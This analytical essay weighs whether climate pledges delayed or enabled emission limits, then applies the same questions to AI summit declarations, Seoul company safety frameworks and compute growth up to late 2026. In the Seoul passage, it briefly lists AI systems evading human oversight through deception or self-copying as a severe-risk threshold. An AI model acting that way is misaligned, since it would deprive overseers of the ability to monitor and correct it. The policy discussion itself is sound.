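The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction. China and Russia have not given general consent, the United States withdrew its consent in the 1980s, and India's consent has wide exceptions. Russia also left the European human-rights system in 2022. In the United States, a federal appeals court dismissed a case by 21 young people in 2020, ruling that it lacked the constitutional power to issue the order they wanted. A small island state could sue a country that does accept the ICJ's jurisdiction, such as Germany or Britain, but those countries' emissions are already falling.

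## Did climate pledges delay constraint or make it possible?

Scholars disagree about the effects of thirty years of climate summits. Some think pledges took the place of real constraint and so delayed it. Others think pledges made possible the laws, markets and lawsuits that later produced constraint. A third group thinks the summits mattered little, because domestic politics and the price of technology determined how much fossil fuel countries burned.

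| Pledge | What did governments promise? | Who checked? | What happened? | What would probably have happened otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, 1992 | Rich countries would aim to return to 1990 emissions | Governments reported, and the first COP reviewed the aim | The group met the aim after Soviet industry collapsed | Almost the same |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Binding cuts of about 5% by 2008–12 | Expert teams and a Compliance Committee | All 36 countries that stayed complied | Domestic emissions up to 7% higher, with less leakage |
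| Copenhagen, 2009 | Targets for 2020 that each country chose | Other governments, through reports and consultations | 22 of 34 countries met their targets, seven of them while shifting emissions abroad | Little change in the EU, which had already legislated |
| Paris, 2015 | A new national plan every five years | Experts, who may not judge whether a plan is adequate | Projected warming under current policies fell by about 1°C | Between no change and a few tenths of a degree more warming |
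| Glasgow finance pledge, 2021 | No new public money for fossil fuels abroad after 2022 | Campaigners and researchers | Finance fell by more than 70% by 2024 | A smaller fall |
| Methane pledge, 2021 | A 30% cut worldwide by 2030, with no national shares | UNEP and satellite operators | Emissions are still rising | Perhaps slightly higher emissions |
| Dubai, 2023 | A transition away from fossil fuels, with no amounts | No official body | Governments planned more production than before | Probably the same |

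The last column, which seems to favour the sceptics, compares each pledge only with having no pledge. People who think pledges delayed constraint compare them with a stronger agreement that governments might have reached instead. Those who think pledges made constraint possible look for effects that arrive many years later, often in another country, such as a court order or a cheaper solar panel.

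### The case that pledges caused delay

*Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed nine possible reasons why emissions kept rising, among them lobbying, geopolitics, economic models and the lifestyles of the rich. Power was a recurring theme in all nine reviews. Companies that profit from fossil fuels spread doubt about the science, paid for think tanks and lobbied against climate policies, in some cases while declaring support for the Paris Agreement. The two lead researchers chose their colleagues partly for their ability to criticise orthodox thinking, which may have biased the findings. However, historians have independently documented much of this lobbying.

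The review also shows how delay has made the necessary cuts steeper. Moderate cuts starting around 1990 could have avoided much of the warming that followed. Stoddard and colleagues estimate that rich countries would now have to cut their emissions by more than 10% a year to do their fair share under the Paris Agreement.

Yet Stoddard and colleagues credit the UN process with reporting systems and wider public awareness, and accept that Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris each set off a wave of national climate laws. They also consider treaty design less important than deliberate obstruction, unequal power and the failure of rich countries to lead. These factors explain why the pledges were weak, but they don't show that weak pledges caused delay, because an industry strong enough to block real limits could have blocked them with or without a summit. Defenders of the delay view also have to show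 that a pledge made it easier to put off achievable limits.

### Distant targets and promised technologies

A pledge could delay constraint by replacing a limit today with a target for later. McLaren and Markusson argue in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* that governments have expressed the climate goal in five successive forms since 1992, each with a technology that was supposed to make it affordable.

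| Summit | Form of the goal | Promised technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable greenhouse gas levels in the air | Nuclear power, larger forests, energy efficiency |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts by a given date | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture at power stations |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A maximum concentration of CO2 | Carbon capture, including at plants that burn wood or crops |
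| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A total budget of tonnes | Removing CO2 from the air |
| Paris, 2015 | A temperature limit | Removal on a larger scale, with more methods |

The models used to advise governments help explain the pattern. They find the cheapest route to a target and discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, for example, removing a tonne of CO2 for $200 in fifty years counts as about $17 today, so the model selects it over a cut that costs $50 now, even if nobody has built the technology to do it. When emissions then fail to fall, that technology goes from being a cheap option to being the only way to reach the target on paper. McLaren and Markusson expect technology that reflects sunlight back into space to go through this cycle next.

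They don't accuse the modellers of bad faith, and say the delay may be visible only in hindsight. Their examples come mainly from Britain, where the promise that new plants would be "ready" for carbon capture made it easier to keep building fossil-fuel plants. Almost none of the promised capture capacity exists. Promises and delay went together, but politicians who disliked closing coal plants might have found another excuse without these promises. An American survey experiment by Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues in 2017 gives the argument some independent support. People who read about removing CO2 tended to see climate change as less of a threat, which slightly weakened their support for cutting emissions.

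Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, makes a related criticism of net-zero targets, calling them "an elaborate distraction" in a chapter of *Existential politics* (Green, 2025). In an interview for *COP30 won't tackle fossil fuel companies* (Higgins, 2025), she says the UN process concentrates on "managing tons" through carbon prices, offsets and net-zero accounts, when it should be changing where money goes. She told the climate news outlet Drilled that the summits seek a deal in which everybody wins, although owners of fossil fuels have to lose. Her 2021 review of carbon-pricing studies found that most schemes cut emissions by no more than 2% a year.

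Norway's rising exports and falling domestic emissions fit this criticism well. But Green's remedies, which include a minimum tax on corporate profits and changes to the treaties that let investors sue governments, would also need international agreement. Tax agreements face powerful opposition too, and in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from central parts of the global minimum tax.

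Long-term targets don't always weaken near-term ones. After the German Constitutional Court ruled on the climate law's provisions for the years after 2030, parliament raised the 2030 target as well. The judges could assess the law against an estimated national carbon budget, which most net-zero pledges lack.

### Reassurance, lost effort and weak texts

A pledge might also calm people who would otherwise demand more. Allan (2019), in *Dangerous Incrementalism of the Paris Agreement*, calls Paris dangerous for this reason. By her count, the earlier Cancún pledges covered nearly 87% of world emissions and the Paris plans 94.6%, so Paris mostly repackaged an existing system. But governments and campaigners celebrated it as a solution. Allan read 50 press releases from non-governmental organisations, and only three were negative. Tuvalu, which had denounced the Copenhagen Accord, declared that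 the agreement would save the world by saving Tuvalu.

Praise in a press release doesn't show that voters became complacent. Seth Werfel did find complacency in 2017, in survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. People asked to report their own energy-saving actions became less willing to support a higher carbon tax, apparently because they felt enough was already happening. Nobody has shown that the Paris Agreement had the same effect, and later protests suggest the opposite. The school strikes of 2018 and 2019 drew millions of people, many of whom demanded that governments honour the 1.5°C goal.

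There is less evidence that summits use up diplomatic effort. They do strain small delegations. Anju Sharma, who represented India at Kyoto, told Inside Climate News that her country had three negotiators and the United States had dozens, with even more specialists behind them. She called it "negotiation by exhaustion". But this strain would have delayed constraint only if it kept diplomats from more useful work. The Paris talks evidently didn't stop many of the same governments from agreeing binding limits on hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, ten months later in October 2016.

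It is much easier to document how consensus weakens texts. Stoddard and colleagues blame lobbying for the Paris Agreement's failure to mention fossil fuels. Allan describes how a proposal for governments to review one another's plans before finalising them won little support. In her account, the other parties accepted a treaty without binding targets partly to keep the United States in, but the United States later withdrew.

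It is harder to say whether a stronger text was available. The delay view's most promising case is probably 1992, when a voluntary aim replaced the targets the European Community wanted. Governments took another five years to agree on numerical limits, which took effect eight years after that. But Europe also failed to agree on its own carbon tax in those years, which suggests that its governments weren't ready for strict limits either. At Copenhagen and Paris, the alternative to a weak agreement was more likely to be no agreement than a stronger one.

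### The case that pledges made limits possible

Falkner (2016) argues that because nobody can force a major power to cut its emissions, the Paris Agreement relied on voluntary pledges, with international review and repeated rounds of pledging. Lee (2025), in *The UN climate process remains indispensable*, adds that the process works only when governments fear failure enough to go further than they otherwise would, as they did before Paris. Her argument fits the many emissions targets set in 2015, though governments facing a deadline can also set targets without planning how to meet them.

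Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, offers a fuller theory. In the usual model, each country waits for the others, because cutting emissions costs it money and benefits everyone. Hale (2020), in *Catalytic Cooperation*, names three ways in which climate policy departs from this model:

- **Joint goods:** a cut can also bring private benefits. A city that closes a coal plant gets cleaner air whatever happens abroad.
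- **Different preferences:** some governments, companies and voters want to act even if others do not.
- **Increasing returns:** early action makes later action cheaper, as when the first buyers of solar panels pay for factories that lower the price for everyone else.

If these conditions hold, the main difficulty is getting the first countries to start, and punishing free riders matters less. An agreement can help by setting a common goal, letting willing governments move first and prompting the rest to reconsider every few years. Hale (2020), in *The Paris agreement survived the Trump administration. What happens now?*, points to the new net-zero pledges from China, Japan and South Korea, and to American states and cities that promised to follow the agreement without the federal government. He also admits that the agreement cannot coerce laggards and expects the industries that stand to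 lose most to fight hardest.

Do governments really respond to one another's pledges? Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, tested this on 112 countries whose plans from 2015 and 2021 could be turned into comparable numbers. Seventy-three had strengthened their targets, nine had kept them and 30 had weakened them, despite the expectation of progress in the treaty. Rowan then asked whether a country's new target depended on its partners' earlier ones. In simplified form, the model is

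Tᵢ(2021) = a + b × Tᵢ(2015) + θ × Pᵢ(2015),

where Tᵢ is the percentage cut that country *i* pledged and Pᵢ is the average pledge of its partners. Partners that share more international organisations with the country count for more in the average. If θ is negative, countries relax when their partners promise more. If it is positive, they follow them, and if it is zero they ignore them.

Rowan found a positive θ. When he weighted partners by trade instead, each extra percentage point in their pledges tended to go with about one extra point in a country's own pledge, though most of this effect disappeared once he included political ties. He found no sign that countries took advantage of trading partners with strict targets. But neither the positive θ nor the trade result remained statistically significant when he allowed for differences between regions. Neighbours with similar politics may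 have moved together. The study also measures only promises, and covers a single round that went unusually well.

The later record has been less encouraging. *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet* shows how a new plan can satisfy the progression rule while allowing more emissions, because each country chooses how to measure its own progress. One of the paper's examples is India's plan for 2035, which raises all three of its numerical targets. A target for emissions per unit of GDP can become stricter while total emissions still rise, if the economy grows faster than the ratio falls.

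Pledges may also work by influencing voters in other countries. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran experiments in ten large emitting countries and found that a government's pledge increased support for ambitious policy abroad only if it was unconditional, rather than a promise to act if others did. That supports Hale's emphasis on first movers but counts against the hope that conditional offers will bring reluctant countries along.

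The World Resources Institute credits the UN process with giving countries a common framework for their planning. National climate laws spread after Copenhagen, and banks charged high-emitting firms more after Paris. Both effects count against the claim that pledges are empty, but they look small compared with the constraint that followed one earlier environmental treaty.

### The ozone treaties of 1985 and 1987

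In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy this layer. The Convention did not limit CFCs, because the United States and Europe could not agree on controls. It obliged its parties to cooperate on research and exchange data, and the conference asked governments to keep negotiating.

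Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the late 1990s. Poorer countries had ten more years. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete phase-out and moved it forward to 1996, and a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs. Every country eventually joined. The world has since eliminated about 99% of these substances, and scientists expect ozone over most of the planet to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

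CFCs are also greenhouse gases. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that the Montreal Protocol had reduced greenhouse gas emissions by several times the Kyoto Protocol's target for its first period.

The ozone agreements are the best example for the view that pledges make constraint possible, because the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs, led within three years to the Montreal Protocol, which set strict ones. But ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change in several respects. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits from 1986. It expected American regulation anyway and could sell the substitutes. CFCs were a tiny part of the economy, whereas fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States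 alone, mainly from fewer skin cancers, would be more than a hundred times the cost, and would far exceed it even if no other country acted.

The protocol also required members to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries risked losing both suppliers and customers. No climate treaty has matched this penalty.

Negotiators of the climate convention copied the ozone treaties' design, a framework followed by a protocol, with much poorer results, so that design cannot be what made the Montreal Protocol strong. The Vienna Convention probably helped by keeping officials in talks until the science and the companies' interests changed. It contained no voluntary targets, so it is weak support for them.

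### Solving problems in small groups

In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), Charles Sabel and David Victor dispute part of the claim that the ozone problem was easy to solve. In 1987, they point out, nobody knew how to replace CFCs for many uses. The Montreal Protocol set up committees of engineers from industry and government, with separate groups for uses such as refrigeration, foams and solvents. Electronics companies, for example, had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC, but found they could use water-based cleaners instead or change the soldering so the boards needed no cleaning. Where the engineers found no substitute, their committee could recommend an exemption. Companies cooperated because those that did nothing would still face the ban.

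Sabel and Victor want climate policy to work in the same way. A few governments and firms with a strong reason to act would work on one industry, set provisional goals, compare results and revise the goals as they learned. Once a solution worked, they would use trade rules or access to their markets to spread it. In their account, UN summits did little because nearly 200 governments tried to agree on goals before anyone knew how to meet them. They still think the Paris Agreement is useful as a broad framework that gives such groups legitimacy.

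Their model depends heavily on the penalty for not trying. The coalition that met in Santa Marta in 2026 is small and willing, but a member that stops working on its roadmap faces no penalty, and Colombia left within months. A ban on CFCs was a credible threat because the United States and Europe were the largest markets and had already begun to regulate. A similar threat in steel or cement would need a large importer willing to pay higher prices for some years, and would probably provoke retaliation.

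### Domestic winners and losers

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) explains climate policy as the result of conflict within countries, between groups that would lose from it, such as coal owners and miners, and groups that would gain. On this account, a treaty changes little unless it changes which side is stronger. The paper holds that most of these arguments are wrong to treat fear of free riders as the main obstacle. If it were, governments would match one another's policies and do little without an agreement, and the paper finds scant evidence of either. For example, the EU went ahead and built its carbon market after George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001.

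The same event often fits both explanations. American senators said they opposed Kyoto because it exempted China and India, which sounds like fear of free riding. But many represented states with coal mines and heavy industry, and might have voted the same way if the treaty had bound both countries.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in *Comment* that a failure to match policies does not refute the free-rider theory, because in their model, when some countries cut emissions, others have a reason to emit more. Rowan found neither that response nor the indifference to other countries that a purely domestic explanation implies, at least before he allowed for regional differences. The two explanations can be combined. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* describes how fossil-fuel producers, who would bear concentrated costs, pass them on to consumers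 or lobby to prevent them. Governments under that pressure then fail to cooperate internationally.

*Defund the COPs*, an opinion piece in Breakthrough Journal, says the summits and the Paris Agreement have not significantly changed the path of world emissions, and calls the idea that they averted catastrophe "risible". It is right that some of the apparent progress comes from comparing today's forecasts with old ones that assumed an implausible boom in coal. But a small effect on emissions so far doesn't rule out a larger one later, if the pledges helped make clean energy cheap.

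### Where cheap solar power and batteries came from

The cost of electricity from large solar farms and the price of lithium-ion battery packs have both fallen by about 90% since 2010. In many countries a new solar farm is now cheaper than a new coal plant, so a government can add clean power without caring about the climate. The enabling view is largely right if pledges caused much of that fall; otherwise, the sceptics have the better explanation for the slowdown in emissions.

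Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper each time the world's total production has doubled. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) attributed the fall to engineering changes such as cheaper silicon, more efficient cells and larger factories. They estimate that policies that created demand for panels caused about 60% of the decline between 1980 and 2012.

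Germany created much of that demand. From 2000 its renewable energy law guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years, and the law's official explanation cited the country's share of the Kyoto target. In 2009 the EU added binding national targets for renewable energy, partly to strengthen its position before Copenhagen. But Germany would probably have subsidised some solar power without Kyoto. It had passed an earlier version of the law in 1990, before the Convention existed, with support from opponents of nuclear power and owners of small hydroelectric plants.

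At the end of 2010 the world had about 40 gigawatts of solar capacity, of which Germany had 18. Without the German panels, the total would have been 22 gigawatts, a little less than one doubling behind. With prices falling 20% per doubling, panels would then have cost roughly a fifth more. The market was growing so fast that other buyers might have made up the difference within a couple of years. This estimate of Germany's effect is probably too low, because German orders also persuaded Chinese firms to build the factories that later supplied everyone else. Still, it suggests that most of the price fall had other causes, even if Kyoto is given a generous share of the credit.

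The largest of those causes was Chinese industrial policy. Local governments gave solar companies cheap land and loans, mainly to create jobs and exports. When European demand weakened after 2011, Beijing introduced its own guaranteed price, which kept the factories busy. China now has more than 80% of world capacity at every main stage of panel manufacturing. Its leaders also wanted cleaner air and less imported fuel, and these motives would have existed without the COPs. Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism paid for many Chinese dams and wind farms but hardly any solar power.

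The summits contributed even less to batteries. Sony put the first commercial lithium-ion battery on sale in 1991, for portable electronics, and sales of phones and laptops funded the next two decades of improvement. In 1990, California required carmakers to develop electric vehicles because of smog. China began subsidising them in 2009 to build a car industry that could compete abroad and to reduce oil imports. Climate targets later enlarged the market, especially in Europe, where limits on CO2 from new cars pushed manufacturers towards electric models.

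### What evidence would settle the dispute

Cabinet papers could support the delay view if they showed ministers dropping a limit they had been ready to adopt because a new pledge made it look unnecessary. Historians can already look for this in the records of the early 1990s. Surveys could also support it if people who had read about a new climate agreement were less willing to accept a carbon tax than people who had not.

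If the enabling view is right, a law, court order or investment that followed a summit should survive a change of ruling party more often than a similar measure with no international pledge behind it. The American withdrawals offer a test. If other countries' plans for 2040, due in 2030, weaken by more than elections and energy prices explain, a large emitter's membership mattered. If they don't, governments were probably following their own interests all along.

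The sceptics' best evidence comes from countries that have bought clean technology without making strong pledges. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, equal to more than a third of the capacity of its existing power stations, largely because households and factories wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid electricity. Ethiopia banned imports of petrol and diesel cars the same year, mainly to save foreign currency. Climate summits had little to do with either decision, although both relied on products that had become cheap partly because other governments had set targets.

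## What governments and companies have pledged on AI since 2023

Governments have been making joint promises about frontier AI for only three years, so there is much less to judge than in climate policy. The same four questions apply, and two can be answered briefly. None of the joint texts commits a government to reduce any activity by a measurable amount, and none assigns a named body to check compliance.

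### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the risks together while each built its own policies. They would cooperate "as appropriate" and allow for "national circumstances". The only date in the text is 2024, when they planned to meet again.

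In a more specific side agreement at Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access. Later that year the institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so some of the companies eventually kept the promise.

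Governments came closest to a limit in Seoul in May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) reproduces the three documents they signed. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed a general declaration and an annex on scientific cooperation. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included helping people make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight through deception or self-copying. Their "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024).

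At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, governments signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI but adopted no such thresholds. Krishnamurthy reports in *AI Action Summit* that China, India, the European Commission and more than 50 other countries signed, and that the summit sidelined discussion of risk. The United States and Britain did not sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security.

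Both countries endorsed the next declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, including China and Russia, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91, which includes organisations. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Governments mostly just "take note of" or "recognize" other voluntary documents, such as guiding principles for retraining workers.

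Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of countries backing the declaration tripled, and the text lost nearly all its content on safety. COP decisions have often weakened in the same way when every party had to accept them. But France and India, as hosts, had also shifted the focus to investment and wider access to AI, and governments that didn't share Britain's 2023 worries had little reason to add them to a declaration on those topics.

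The early summits did produce institutions. The governments at Bletchley backed an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. Britain and the United States announced safety institutes around the time of the summit. In Seoul, leaders stated a "shared ambition" to link such bodies, and the resulting network first met in November 2024. Britain already had an AI taskforce and would probably have set up an institute anyway, but the summits contributed substantially to the creation of the report and the network. Like the emission inventories that the 1992 Convention required, these help governments measure a problem without limiting what anyone does.

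### Calls for firmer rules in 2026

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue and a scientific panel in resolution *A/RES/79/325* (2025). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and produces nothing binding. Its two co-chairs write a summary, which has less political weight because governments do not negotiate it, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two are that AI offers benefits alongside risks, and that countries have very unequal access to computing power and skills.

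In September, over 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, called for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The same month, AI executives brought together by President Donald Trump signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

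On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and omits one company, Sakana AI, without explanation. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

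The signatories went further than governments had at any of the four earlier summits. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format. The developers among them promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks.

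The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which has no effect in a country whose authorities have set none. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text has no deadlines or shared risk limits, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Verification seems to have been a late addition. Canada's copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that urgently need results, while the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

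Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres can't oblige any government to respond, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to press governments to meet the deadline. The summit's own call to action mainly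 urges more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

| Text | Who signed | Limit on a quantity | Date | Named reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China | None | Next meeting in 2024 | None |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, with the US but not China | None | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | None |
| Seoul companies, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Thresholds that each company sets | Safety framework by the Paris summit | None |
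| Paris summit, 2025 | More than 50 countries, with China but not the US or Britain | None | Only later meetings | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, with the US and China | None | None | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies by 10 November, without the US or China | None | None | "Qualified independent evaluators", not named |

### The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul

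The company commitments made in Seoul are the closest thing in AI to pledge and review. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the text and lists the sixteen original signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised that, before the Paris summit in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks.

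A company's framework had to define, with specific examples, the thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable. It also had to explain how the company would stay below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is a constraint in the strict sense, and no government has made a similar one.

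Companies choose their own thresholds, much as governments choose their own NDCs. Companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The arrangement has fewer checks than the Paris Agreement. It has no second deadline, no expectation that each framework will be stricter than the last, and no official review. A company need only explain "how, if at all," outsiders help judge whether it follows its framework.

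*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American research group that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Twenty had signed the pledge by then, so at least eight were late. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline and finished it that August.

Some companies would have published these documents anyway. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI first published theirs in February 2025. Several would probably have published later, or not at all, without the promise and its deadline. Governments produced emissions targets before the Paris climate summit in much the same way.

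*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to grade the resulting frameworks. It uses 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so much of the shortfall comes from practices that no company had written down.

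All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most scored close to zero on promises to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Some had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, and without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision was sensible.

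These scores rate companies' written frameworks. A company may ignore a precise framework, or have careful engineers despite a vague one. The standard is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop theirs. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter regulation, also considers companies' conduct in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025 it gave no company more than a C+ overall, or more than a D for plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

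Companies have sometimes acted on their thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and filters because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI added similar safeguards two months later. These measures were more than a formality, since they cost money and annoyed some legitimate users, but both companies still released their products.

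The promise to stop has held up less well. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready in advance, arguing that stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on. Both companies explained the changes publicly, as the Seoul text requires, so neither clearly broke it. Both cited competition as the reason, though a company that simply wanted to keep building would probably do the same.

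By late 2026 nobody had set a second round of voluntary frameworks. The Paris Call lists the Seoul commitments among its groundwork, but only five of the original sixteen Seoul companies signed the Call: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

### What companies and states built meanwhile

The AI industry grew very fast while governments met. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations developers use to train their models. The spending figures come from company filings and the plans companies gave investors.

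| Measure | 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for one of the largest models | GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Grok 4 in July 2025, about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $150 billion | About $410 billion in 2025, with about $650 billion planned at the start of 2026 |

The largest known training runs therefore grew about 25-fold in a little over two years. Newer models may well have used more, but developers rarely publish the figure. Some of the spending is not for AI, since Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery vans, but data centres account for most of the increase. These four companies' planned spending for 2026 equals more than half of the $1.1 trillion that the world invests in oil, gas and coal each year.

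State programmes expanded too. The British government used the 2023 Bletchley summit to announce £225 million for a supercomputer in Bristol. In May 2024, the same week as the Seoul summit, China set up a state fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its chip industry. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. At the Paris summit three weeks later, Macron presented €109 billion of mostly private investment in France, and the European Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion for AI across the EU.

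India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the New Delhi summit a great success and said that India had secured more than $250 billion of commitments to invest in infrastructure, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Such totals mix new money with old plans, and companies may never spend some of the amount pledged.

Recent COP hosts faced criticism for approving oil and gas projects, whereas France and India announced AI investments at the AI summits they hosted and presented them as achievements of those summits. The investments did not contradict the declarations the two countries had signed, because no AI declaration calls for anyone to build less.

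### Which figure corresponds to emissions?

Training computation is the closest match for emissions. Researchers can estimate it, the companies using it and their countries can be identified, and more of it has generally produced more capable models. But unlike a tonne of CO2, which causes the same warming whoever emits it, a given amount of computation can produce a fairly harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on the data, training and safeguards.

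Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, as researchers find better methods. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, matching its performance in two years would take about an eighth as many. A fixed limit on computation would therefore become easier to get around over time, unlike a limit on CO2.

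Spending on data centres resembles investment in oil and gas fields. Companies pay first and recover the money only by using what they have built, which gives them and their governments a reason to oppose limits later. The comparison is loose because data centres also run search engines, hospital records and existing AI models, so much of the money does not go towards training the next frontier system. AI chips also become outdated within several years, so they commit companies to a shorter period of use than the gas plant that Australia has approved until 2070.

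The biggest weakness in the comparison is that governments agreed on a temperature limit but have never agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. The temperature limit allows researchers to calculate a production gap for fossil fuels. If the ministers in Seoul had produced their thresholds for AI, researchers could at least have begun to compare them with what companies were building.

### Binding law and whether the summits helped

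Governments have made binding rules on AI since 2023, but outside the summits. The most important is the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025 it has covered any provider that offers general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

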